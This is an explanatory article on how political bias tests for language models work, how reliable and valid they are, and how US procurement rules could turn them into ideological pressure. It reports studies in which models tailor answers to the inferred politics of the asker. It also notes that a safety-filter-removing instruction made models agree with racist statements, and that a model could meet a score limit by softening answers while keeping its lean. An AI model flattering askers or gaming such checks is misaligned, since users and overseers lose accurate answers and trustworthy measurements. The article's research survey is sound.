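# Political bias tests for language models and their use as a means of ideological pressure

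## What a political bias test is and what would make it valid

A political bias test turns a language model's answers on political matters into a score or verdict about its leaning. Researchers have published such tests since at least January 2023. For most of that time little depended on the results, but in the United States federal contracts can now depend on them. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Defense Department's head of contracting policy called compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has also written a contract clause that reserves the government's right to test models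 for "bias" and "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend the use of a model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

These requirements are not based on any agreed measure of neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that the field has no shared definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls this an open research problem. The academic paper *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also finds it unclear how to define neutrality for a model or measure it at scale. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo on how agencies should apply the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), lists vendors'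 own bias evaluations among the documents an agency may request, but it names no test or passing score.

### Where a model's political answers come from

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is an AI system that answers written prompts in ordinary language. Its core is a very large set of numbers, which developers adjust in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the numbers until the system is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. The mix of newspapers, forums and books in that text determines which endings are likely for a sentence that begins "The minimum wage should". Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, credit earlier work by Feng and colleagues with tracing political bias from pre-training text into software that detects hate speech and misinformation.

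A pre-trained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Typically, people compare or rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers these raters prefer. The raters are not a cross-section of any electorate, and Debevc and colleagues mention the raters' preferences as a possible reason why so many studies place models on the libertarian left. Developers also steer models more directly. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its Claude models towards written character traits, including the aim of answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Even training with no political content can move a score. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that additional training on politically rich texts did not shift models' questionnaire results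 differently from additional training on neutral texts.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user's first message. Changing it requires no training, and whoever runs the model can do so in minutes. Anthropic has found that the system prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's political answers. Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors showed that a small change to the prompt moves many models to a stance that users regard as more neutral. A tester therefore examines a model together with its instructions and settings. When Anthropic compared six models, it ran Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without, and it acknowledged that such differences might affect the results. An agency that buys through a reseller may receive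 yet another configuration.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model has a real opinion that a careful enough test would uncover. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" on the proposition, but disagreed when asked for its "view". On other propositions, the models they tested gave the same answer however the question was worded. They concluded that the models fell somewhere between a single stable persona and a wide range of possible speakers, and thought that more thorough training might make future models more consistent.

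Newer models' answers still change with context. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without a sentence in which the asker identifies as a conservative Republican. The models' answers were closer to those of Democratic than of Republican respondents on 70 to 77% of the questions without that sentence, and on 14 to 43% with it. Neither result is a truer measure of the models' politics. The left lean is real in the sense that it appears whenever the asker gives no political identity, but a conservative user who mentions their politics may get quite different answers.

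### The steps of a test

Whoever designs a political bias test must decide which questions to ask, how to elicit answers, how to score them, which result counts as unbiased, and how far a model can deviate from that result before it fails. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation illustrates most of these decisions.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. It took the topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes over matters such as parenting. Stray and colleagues used only 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, and left out purely factual disputes, such as whether the climate is changing. In their results, Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, so a tester could shift its overall score in either direction by choosing which issues to include.

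The tester then gets answers from the model using either a fixed-answer test, which makes it choose from listed options such as "agree" or "disagree", or an open-ended test, which lets it write freely. Some open-ended tests use paired prompts, two requests that differ only in their political side, and compare how well the model responds to each. The tester chooses every part of the set-up, including the language and the order of the options.

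A formula can score a fixed-answer test, but free text has to be read by a person or by another model acting as an AI judge. OpenAI used GPT-5 as the judge and instructed it to penalise five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without a valid reason. A tester who thought refusing to answer was the most neutral response would not have penalised refusals, and models that refuse more often would have scored better.

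A test also needs a neutral point, the result that counts as unbiased. On OpenAI's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, it is zero, but even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity did not score zero. Questionnaires usually imply that the middle of the scale is neutral, although Debevc and colleagues note that a model answering at random will also land there on average. Stray and colleagues observe that nobody has made a case for treating the zero of such a scale as "neutral", or for using the other obvious candidate, the distribution of public opinion.

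A pass mark is necessary only when a decision depends on the result. OpenAI did not set one. Its worst-scoring older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107. The evaluation gives a buyer no basis for choosing between a limit of 0.10, which would reject both models, and a limit of 0.15, which would accept both.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and educational researchers have long judged tests on two separate properties, reliability and construct validity. Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when it is repeated or trivially reworded. Construct validity is how well it measures what it is said to measure, which is called the construct. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guide of three American professional bodies, validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of a score, so a test may be valid for one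 purpose and useless for another. Researchers who derive social measures from text, as in *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), draw on the same literature.

With language models, unreliability has two sources, which Debevc and colleagues separate with a standard identity. Let C be the score and s the set-up, meaning the wording, language, answer format and so on:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

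The first term is how much the score varies when the set-up stays the same. The second is how much the average score changes from one set-up to another. A tester who repeats a single prompt a hundred times learns only about the first, and may report a steady result that swapping one word for a synonym would overturn. Debevc and colleagues instead sampled 300 set-ups per model and averaged across them, which makes the score more reliable but does not show what it measures.

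Suppose a school measures how much its pupils read by counting the books on their bedroom shelves. Two people counting on different days will get the same number, so the measure is reliable. But it isn't valid, because a child who borrows three novels a week from the library but owns few books scores close to zero, while a child with a shelf of unread books gets the top score. Scores are also systematically higher for children whose families buy books.

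Something similar can happen with political tests. Anthropic checked its AI judge by having other models grade a sample of the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, compared with 85% among human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement is mostly evidence of reliability, though Anthropic presents it as a check on validity. Judges that follow the same written instructions will all overlook any form of bias the instructions omit.

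To be valid, a test must also define what it measures, and "bias" can mean several things. Questionnaires record which opinions a model endorses. Anthropic's paired prompts measure whether it helps both sides equally well. Stray and colleagues ask whether people on opposite sides of an issue approve of the same answer, and they point out that a refusal could be free of slant and still fail by that standard. The executive order adds another definition by forbidding developers to "intentionally encode" ideological judgments that the user did not ask for and cannot readily see. Testers cannot determine from outputs alone whether a developer intended a lean or it came unintentionally from raters' preferences.

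Three kinds of evidence usually bear on validity. One is content coverage, or whether the questions represent everything the tester claims to measure. The tests have obvious gaps here. The Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire that many researchers have used, dates from 2001, and Debevc and colleagues know of no substantial revision since. Anthropic's evaluation deals mainly with current US politics and gives every topic equal weight, regardless of how much the public cares about it.

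A valid test should also agree with other measures, and political bias tests do better on this criterion. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combines four methods because questionnaires may be miscalibrated, including a comparison of models' wording with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Törnberg and Schimmel found a left lean in all six of their models on three separate instruments. Stray and colleagues used human ratings of free text and found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal and only Grok's did not. Such different methods would be unlikely to agree if the models had no lean. Agreement among questionnaires deserves less weight than agreement between questionnaires and human ratings, because questionnaires share a format and so may share an error. When Törnberg and Schimmel changed the asker's stated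 politics, scores on the Political Compass Test and on the opinion survey both moved to the right.

The evidence is thinnest on whether the tests predict how a model behaves in use, which is what a buyer most needs to know. Röttger and colleagues found that on roughly one proposition in three, the two models they compared mostly agreed when choosing from a list and mostly disagreed when writing freely. Debevc and colleagues told models to adopt political personas and then detect hate speech. The personas had a modest effect, smaller than that of model size or the group under attack, and a persona's position on the political compass did not translate simply into bias in the task. An agency that wants to know how a model will summarise public comments on a proposed rule would learn little from the model's questionnaire score. OMB accepts that the use matters, noting in its memo that neutrality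 will probably be less relevant than truthfulness for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

### From a weak test to political pressure

Critics of neutrality rules fear that a government or company could use a bias test to favour its own ideology. That fear combines four claims: existing tests have weak validity, weak validity gives the tester discretion over the result, penalties turn that discretion into pressure on developers, and the pressure favours the tester's ideology. Each claim needs its own evidence, since any of them could be false even if the others are true.

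The claim about validity would be wrong if different kinds of tests agreed with one another and also predicted what models do in ordinary use. The first condition is already partly met. Even with a fully valid test of a model's political leaning, people would still have to decide what counts as neutral.

How much discretion a tester has depends on procedure as well as measurement. A tester that publishes its questions and pass mark in advance, and lets people from opposing camps approve them, has little room to arrange a result, even if the test is crude. Someone other than the government may also hold this discretion. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, objects that the OMB memo allows vendors to evaluate themselves. When developers test their own models, the worry is that they will mark them leniently.

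Whether a penalty pressures developers depends on its size, how likely the government is to impose it, and how much compliance costs. A developer that can satisfy an agency with a separate system prompt has little reason to change the model that everyone else uses. But even an unenforced clause may have an effect if developers adjust their models as a precaution.

The claim that a test is used for ideological pressure needs separate evidence, because a bad test may err in no particular direction. Most measurements so far find that models lean left, and a buyer that presses for less of this lean may simply be correcting a fault in a product it pays for. Showing ideological pressure would require evidence that the questions, the neutral point or the enforcement tolerate bias toward the tester's own side, for instance that a left-leaning model fails while a model leaning equally far right passes.

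## Questionnaires with fixed answers

The first researchers to test the politics of chatbots mostly used fixed-answer questionnaires written for people. These are cheap to run and produce a number that a buyer could compare with a limit. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which most existing studies rely on, according to Kamal and colleagues. Researchers have also examined it in enough detail to show how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the tester.

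### How the Political Compass Test produces a score

The test is a web page with 62 single-sentence propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Röttger and colleagues count seven on the respondent's country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, five on religion and six on sex. For each one, the respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

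The website converts the answers into two coordinates, each between -10 and +10. The economic coordinate runs from left to right and the social coordinate from libertarian to authoritarian. In most published results, models fall in the libertarian-left quadrant, where both coordinates are negative.

The website's owners have not published the formula. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it in September 2026 by submitting 372 complete sets of random answers and fitting a linear model to the coordinates that came back. When they tried the model on 50 answer sets that they had kept out of the fitting, its typical error was about 0.003 points. The formula is a pair of weighted sums:

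economic coordinate = constant + weights of the answers to 18 economic propositions

social coordinate = constant + weights of the answers to 43 social propositions

No proposition counts towards both coordinates. One, about restraining multinationals that create monopolies, counts towards neither. Debevc and colleagues tried all four answers to it on the official site and got the same result each time. In an earlier reconstruction, other researchers got slightly different counts, 17 economic and 45 social items, but *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same division into 18 and 43.

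Both axes are equally long, so each of the few economic answers has to count for more. Switching one economic answer between its two extreme options moves the coordinate by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social item moves it by 0.47. (Multiplying 18 by 1.11, or 43 by 0.47, gives about 20, the full length of an axis.)

A few answers can therefore change a model's economic label. For *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues ran the test ten times on each of 26 models and submitted the answers to the official site. On average, GPT-4o scored -2.8 on the economic axis and -4.9 on the social axis. If three of its economic answers changed from the most left-wing option to the most right-wing one and the other 59 answers stayed the same, its economic score would rise by about 3.3 points to +0.5, and the site would plot it right of centre.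 Three equally large changes to its social answers would raise its social score only to about -3.5. The table repeats this calculation for six models, using average weights.

| Model | Economic score | Social score | Full reversals needed to cross the economic midpoint | Full reversals needed to cross the social midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | -0.4 | -5.8 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | -2.8 | -4.9 | 3 | 11 |
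| Llama 4 Maverick | -4.2 | -4.1 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | -4.6 | -5.5 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | -5.4 | -6.1 | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -6.5 | -7.8 | 6 | 17 |

The heavy weights also make the economic coordinate vary more by chance. If answers were purely random, it would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, compared with about 1.2 for the social coordinate, based on the variances that Debevc and colleagues calculate.

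The social axis has a different weakness, which is that its 43 items are split 31 to 12 between those where agreement moves the score in one direction and those where it moves the score in the other. A model that picks "strongly disagree" every time therefore ends up 4.36 points from the centre, so a habit of agreeing or disagreeing can look like a view about authority. The economic items are balanced. Agreement counts as right-wing on nine and as left-wing on the other nine, so a model that gives the same answer to all of them scores zero on that axis.

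### Forcing a model to choose

Most later criticism of these tests starts from the paper by Röttger and colleagues, who searched the literature up to February 2024 and found 12 articles that had used the Political Compass Test on a language model. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options. Only three went beyond repeating the same prompts and checked whether the results survived changes to the test. Eight did not report the settings used to generate the answers. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only five tested any other model.

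Röttger and colleagues then gave the propositions and the four options to ten models of that time, without requiring them to pick an option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth GPT model gave only one. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions. Even the most compliant models, two versions of Mistral 7B, failed to pick an option for about a quarter of the propositions.

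The researchers read 100 of these invalid answers and classed only 6% as refusals. In 63% the model set out arguments for both sides, and in 95% it stressed that it could not express an opinion. Many people would call a two-sided answer the neutral response to a contested proposition, but the questionnaire has no way to record it, so a tester has to stop the model from giving one before scoring can begin.

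The wording used to make a model pick an option affects which models get a score at all. Röttger and colleagues tried four prompts of increasing force, from a plain instruction to answer only with the label to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 versions gave almost no valid answers under any of the prompts, while at least 80.6% of GPT-3.5's answers were valid under each. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with the threats. One version of Mistral 7B gave a valid answer every time.

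In the next experiment, the researchers kept the two most compliant models and varied only the question that introduced each proposition, using ten wordings with the same meaning. GPT-3.5 scored (-1.5, -1.9) when they asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (-3.2, -4.4) when they told it to "state" its opinion. Mistral's score moved from (-3.6, -5.2) to (-6.0, -3.5). Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14.

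A tester could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount for each wording. GPT-3.5 scored more moderately when the question asked how it "perceives" a proposition than with the other wording, while Mistral scored further left on the economic axis. An agency that rejected every model below -2 on that axis would have passed GPT-3.5 with one verb and failed it with another.

The answer format also mattered. When the same two models wrote freely instead of choosing from fixed options, they switched sides on about a third of the propositions, always from agreement to disagreement. Most changes on economic items were towards the right, and most on social items were towards the libertarian end. The fixed options had therefore made both models look more left-wing and more authoritarian than their free writing did. Part of the reason may be that they tended to agree with any statement that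 came with fixed options.

These figures come from models available in January 2024 and do not carry over to current ones. Newer models give usable answers far more often, but researchers still demand such answers. Sakhawat and colleagues told the 26 models they tested to output only a code for one of the four options and added that the test was "NOT about your personal beliefs". When a model complies, it is hard to tell whether its answer reflects a default opinion, a prediction of what a typical respondent would choose, or only the instruction to pick an option.

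### Prompt wording, further training and language

Kamal and colleagues tested the sensitivity to wording with more statistical rigor. They ran the ten wordings from Röttger and colleagues on four small open models and varied three technical settings that control how a model selects its next word. Only one setting had a significant effect on the scores, and only in one model. Wording had a strong effect on economic scores and a less consistent one on social scores. On a second questionnaire, the 8 Values test, wording significantly affected every score of every model.

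Their other experiment, mentioned earlier, compared political and neutral training texts. They fine-tuned (further trained) each model on one neutral and one politically charged dataset for each of four tasks: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. The original and retrained models together produced 2,693 test results. Even neutral data significantly shifted Llama 3's social score on all four tasks, while political data did so on three. Mistral's scores shifted on both axes after every kind of training.

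Kamal and colleagues argue that people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and that a test on which models appear to do so may not be measuring politics. The comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning alters a model in a way that reading does not alter a person. Training on summaries could easily change how a model follows instructions or picks from a list. But the score would then be changing for reasons unrelated to political opinion, which is also a weakness in the questionnaire. This is a practical problem for buyers too, because a vendor that adapts a model to an agency's paperwork may change its score without meaning to, and a result for the original model would not cover the version the agency receives.

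Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect, and the study by Debevc and colleagues is more useful for judging it. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, each in 300 set-ups that differed in language, instructions, framing, the order of the options, and whether the options carried letters or numbers. For each proposition, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each of the four options instead of collecting a single answer. This let them separately estimate the two sources of unreliability described earlier.

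Language was one of the largest influences and often shifted a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instructions, the labels on the options and their order also had measurable effects. Compressing the model to save memory had the smallest effect. A shift of 0.8 points is smaller than the effect of fully reversing one answer on an economic item, so it would not change the quadrant of a model at -5, but it could easily decide whether a model close to a pass mark passes.

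Some single instructions had a much larger effect. One framing included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a version of the test where models wrote an answer before choosing an option, all 12 model variants had more authoritarian social scores with this instruction, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. The models had become more likely to agree with any statement they were shown, including one about racial superiority.

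Testers can make a model always return its most likely answer, which removes random variation between runs. Debevc and colleagues found that this also makes the scores more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and that for the larger models the total uncertainty stays roughly the same.

The effect of language is also difficult to interpret. The official translations of the questionnaire may not be equivalent, and *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* states that its main design cannot show whether a difference comes from the model, the translation or both. Debevc and colleagues also doubt that the models reason differently about politics in each language. In their tests, a model told to act as a left-wing libertarian stayed nearest to that corner of the compass in all 14 languages.

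### Real parliamentary motions in place of test items

Some of these faults are specific to the Political Compass Test, with its short list of broad slogans from 2001. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) replaced the slogans with proposals that legislators had voted on. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, and the votes of 9 to 15 parties in each country. Because they took all the motions from a given period, they did not have to decide which issues represent politics. They also removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the part that proposes an action.

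Each language model had to vote for or against every motion, though in Spain it could also abstain. The researchers then compared its votes with those of the parties. To place models and parties on the same map, they used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on economic and cultural scales. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it unchanged to the language models' votes. In checks that left out one party at a time, votes accounted for 81 to 97% of the variation in the parties' ratings.

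In all three countries, the language models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Their positions on the map were more moderate. In the Netherlands, their economic scores were roughly 4 to 6, around the middle of the survey's 0-to-10 scale. Chen and colleagues call this centre-left because Dutch progressive parties score in the same range. On the cultural scale, the same models were much closer to the Christian Democrats than to the greens. Whether these positions count as left-leaning depends on whether the tester compares the models with the midpoint of the scale or with the parties in parliament.

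A second experiment needs no ideological midpoint. Chen and colleagues presented each motion again with the name of a party as its sponsor and measured how the model's support changed. For a model l, a party x and n motions, their index is

EBI(l, x) = (1/n) × Σ [R(x, i) − R(−, i)] × 100%

where R is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against, and the dash stands for motion i without a sponsor. If the party's name makes no overall difference, the index is zero. For right-wing parties it was often clearly negative, most consistently in GPT-4o mini, which became less willing to support the same text once a conservative or far-right party had supposedly proposed it. Left-wing parties attracted no comparable penalty. A defender of the models could reply that a sponsor's name carries real information about what a vague motion is for. Even so, an identical text getting a different vote is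 closer to what most people mean by bias than a coordinate on a compass is.

Rewording changed the answers less here than in the earlier experiments. Smaller models sometimes changed their vote when the researchers rephrased the instruction, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did, and the overall pattern held for all of them. In the earlier work, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of 62 Political Compass propositions. The two teams used different rewordings and perhaps different versions of the model, so their results are only loosely comparable. One possible reason for the difference is that a motion calling for a specific government action leaves less room for interpretation than a slogan.

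The benchmark still relies on forced choice, and most of the models in it are small or old. Its agreement figures can also mislead, because a model that tends to vote "for" will agree more with parties that support most motions, whatever their ideology. This problem affects the results for party names less, because they compare each model with itself.

### The evidence for a consistent direction

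Questionnaire results contain more than noise, since models are not scattered across the political compass. In the rewording experiment of Röttger and colleagues, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, although the wording changed how far left they appeared.

The broadest evidence that language models give left-of-centre answers comes from *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024). Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models, and each model took each questionnaire ten times, for 2,640 completed tests. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis. Most of the other questionnaires also placed them left of centre. The American edition of a party-matching quiz put the models closer to Democrats and Greens than to Republicans and Libertarians, and the British edition put them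 closer to Labour and the Liberal Democrats than to the Conservatives. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the models as centrist.

Repeated runs in Rozado's study gave similar results, with a typical variation of 6.7% for chat models. Rozado drew a new wording at random for every question, so the effects of wording probably largely cancelled out within each test. Röttger and colleagues, who found large swings, used a single wording for all 62 propositions, which let its effect accumulate. Varying the wording within each run should therefore give a more stable score.

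Later studies found similar results. In the study by Sakhawat and colleagues, every model landed in the libertarian-left quadrant except Cohere's Command R, which was also left of centre on economics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) averaged over both orders of the options, in case the model favoured whichever came first, and its baseline model fell firmly in the same quadrant. Debevc and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that the largest Gemma model leaned libertarian-left on about 70% of the propositions, where chance would give 50%. The smallest Gemma model was at exactly 50%. It landed near the centre of the compass because it did not respond to the content of the questions, rather than because its answers were politically moderate.

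The same caution applies to base models, which have had only pre-training. They scored near the centre in Rozado's 2024 study, but this is weak evidence that the left lean arises entirely in later training, because 42% of their responses were invalid and the software that classified their answers agreed with a human reader only 56% of the time. When Rozado returned to the question in 2025, base models again scored near the centre on three questionnaires but showed a very mild left lean when tested with three other methods. Incoherent answers may explain the difference.

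Rozado's 11 questionnaires probably provide fewer than 11 separate pieces of evidence. In each one, the model has to choose among fixed answers to a person's political statements. Rozado chose most of the questionnaires from the top results of a Google search. One of them, the Political Coordinates Test, comes from a website that also offers a quiz on which Greek god the visitor resembles, as Röttger and colleagues point out.

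That habit may produce part of the lean. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person putting the survey questions to them, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format as the clue. The models also predicted that this person wanted the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time, close to the 87% for someone introduced as a progressive Democrat. Accordingly, introducing the asker as a progressive changed the answers very little, whereas introducing the asker as a conservative Republican moved five of the six models to the right of the midpoint on the Political Compass Test. GPT-5, for example, went from -1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from -2 to +2.

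Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that models' reports about their expectations are weak evidence of how they produce answers. Also, the asker gives no political identity in nearly every study described here, and under that condition the political direction of the answers is about as well established as anything in this field.

### From a direction to a position

Applying a pass mark requires knowing not only which way a model leans but also how far, accurately enough to rank models and to separate those just inside the limit from those just outside. Different questionnaires give different positions. Sakhawat and colleagues gave their 26 models the Political Compass Test and two other questionnaires. On economics, Grok 4 scored slightly left of centre on the Compass (-0.4) and right of centre on SapplyValues (+1.5), one of the other two. GPT-5 was further left than Llama 4 Maverick on the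 Compass but less far left on SapplyValues. Across all the models, the correlation between the two economic scores was 0.55.

The social axis did worse. SapplyValues has separate scales for attitudes to state authority and cultural progressivism. The Compass's social score barely correlated with the authority scale (0.05) but clearly correlated with the progressivism scale (-0.64). Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the "libertarian" to "authoritarian" axis mostly measures cultural conservatism. All 26 models fall in one part of the compass, which tends to make correlations low and imprecise, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, an official who read a negative social score as evidence that a model's answers express distrust of the state would probably be wrong.

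Repeating the test does not fix this problem. In the same study, differences between models explained 90% or more of the variation in Compass scores, and Claude 4 Sonnet got the same economic score in all ten runs. But every run used the same prompt, so these results show only that the models' scores are stable when the prompt stays the same.

For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues had seven open models take the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented people, described by their roles, backgrounds and interests. The largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the compass, compared with 14 to 35% for the smallest. Adding an explicit right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in that direction. Larger models follow instructions about character more fully, so as models grow, a default score may become less informative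 about the answers users see in deployment.

A developer could also move a model's score toward the centre without changing much which side its answers favour. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of its economic answers that were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%, but the share that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%. Milder answers bring a coordinate closer to zero, so a model can approach the centre of the compass while still taking the left-wing side nearly as often. If a rule judged models by their coordinates, telling a model to avoid strong answers would be an easy way to comply.

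Results from a practical task add to the doubts about using questionnaire scores to predict how models behave. Sakhawat and colleagues had their models rate the political slant of about 1,000 news articles. A model's economic score on the questionnaires had no significant relationship with its errors on economic news (a correlation of 0.065). On average, the models rated articles as slightly more left-wing than their reference labels, and they correctly identified 19% of far-left articles but only 2% of far-right ones. Some of these apparent errors may not be errors, because the reference labels describe whole publications rather than individual articles. The errors also don't clearly show a left-wing bias, since a person who sees neutral articles as left-leaning is often politically to the right of them.

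## Free answers scored by another AI model

Open-ended tests avoid forced choice but produce thousands of free-text answers, which testers now mostly have another AI model score. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such tests in late 2025, and several independent studies have since borrowed their methods. Federal agencies may ask vendors for such results, and an official may see little more than the final percentage.

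### From two requests to a percentage

Anthropic's test is the easier of the two to follow from start to finish, because the company published its scoring instructions. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a technical description of the test, explains how the company built and scored the paired prompts. Anthropic combined 150 topics in US politics with nine kinds of task, such as arguing for a position or telling a funny story in support of it, to make 1,350 pairs.

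The company uses healthcare as an example. One prompt might ask for an argument that the Democratic Party's health policies are better, and the other for the same argument about the Republican Party's. The tester sends them in separate conversations so that neither answer can influence the other. The model might write three detailed paragraphs for the Democrats and a few bullet points for the Republicans.

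The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then receives both conversations and written scoring instructions (a rubric). It must compare arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories and jokes on originality and execution, and explanations on thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. It must choose A if the first answer is better, B if the second is better, or C if they are similarly helpful.

Anthropic uses the probabilities the judge assigns to the three letters instead of the letter the judge writes. If the judge assigns 0.55 to A, 0.05 to B and 0.40 to C for the healthcare pair, the pair fails because C has to reach 0.5. The model's score is the percentage of pairs it passes, so passing 1,270 of the 1,350 pairs gives a score of 94%.

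This percentage does not measure how uneven the failed pairs were or which side they favoured. A model that helps the Democrats more in all 80 of its failed pairs gets the same 94% as one that favours each party in 40, although only the first has a partisan lean. The judge's preference for A or B would show the difference, but the headline score does not use it.

A model could also score 100% by refusing everything. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reprints a multilingual version of the rubric that counts declining both requests as consistent behaviour. Anthropic therefore has the judge rate each answer separately for refusal and for hedging, on five-point scales. A 1 for hedging means the answer argues clearly and confidently, and a 5 means caveats dominate so much that the reader can hardly make out a position.

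Anthropic counts answers rated 4 or 5 as acknowledging "opposing perspectives". Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share of these answers, 46%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model often considers counterarguments. A user who asked for a persuasive essay might see those counterarguments as a failure to write one.

### The developers' results

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic regards these four as about equally even-handed. GPT-5 passed 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, while Grok 4 almost never refused. Anthropic soon corrected Sonnet 4.5's hedging figure from 28% to 35%. A copy of the technical description archived in June 2026 still describes version 1 of the test, with the same judge.

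OpenAI's judge scores one answer at a time instead of comparing two. The questions on the US border range from a complaint about "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country is being invaded, with a neutral question about security and humanitarian concerns in between. Besides the faults described earlier, the judge checks each answer for dismissing the user's viewpoint or amplifying their charged language.

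On this test, the GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than GPT-4o and o3. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative questions did. One explanation is that the models agreed more readily with angry liberals than with angry conservatives, which would fit the left lean other researchers have found.

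OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one answer in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, the same estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 10% of those answers.

Both companies wrote their own rubrics. OpenAI based its rubric on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and checked the judge against reference answers it had also written. It then used GPT-5 to score four OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Anthropic likewise trains Claude towards the even-handedness its test measures, and its judge was one of the models under test. But Anthropic also tested four competitors' models, and two of them scored slightly higher than Claude, so the test did not simply favour Anthropic's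 own models.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) draws on OpenAI's list of faults but defines four of its own. Its list adds moral judgments that go beyond the evidence and leaves out refusals, so it measures something different from OpenAI's.

### Balanced pairs and one-sided defaults

A model can treat both requests in every pair equally and still favor one side when nobody tells it which side to argue. For example, a model might write equally good essays for and against gun control but recommend stricter gun laws whenever a user asks how to reduce shootings. It would do well on paired essay requests, though many users would call its ordinary answers biased.

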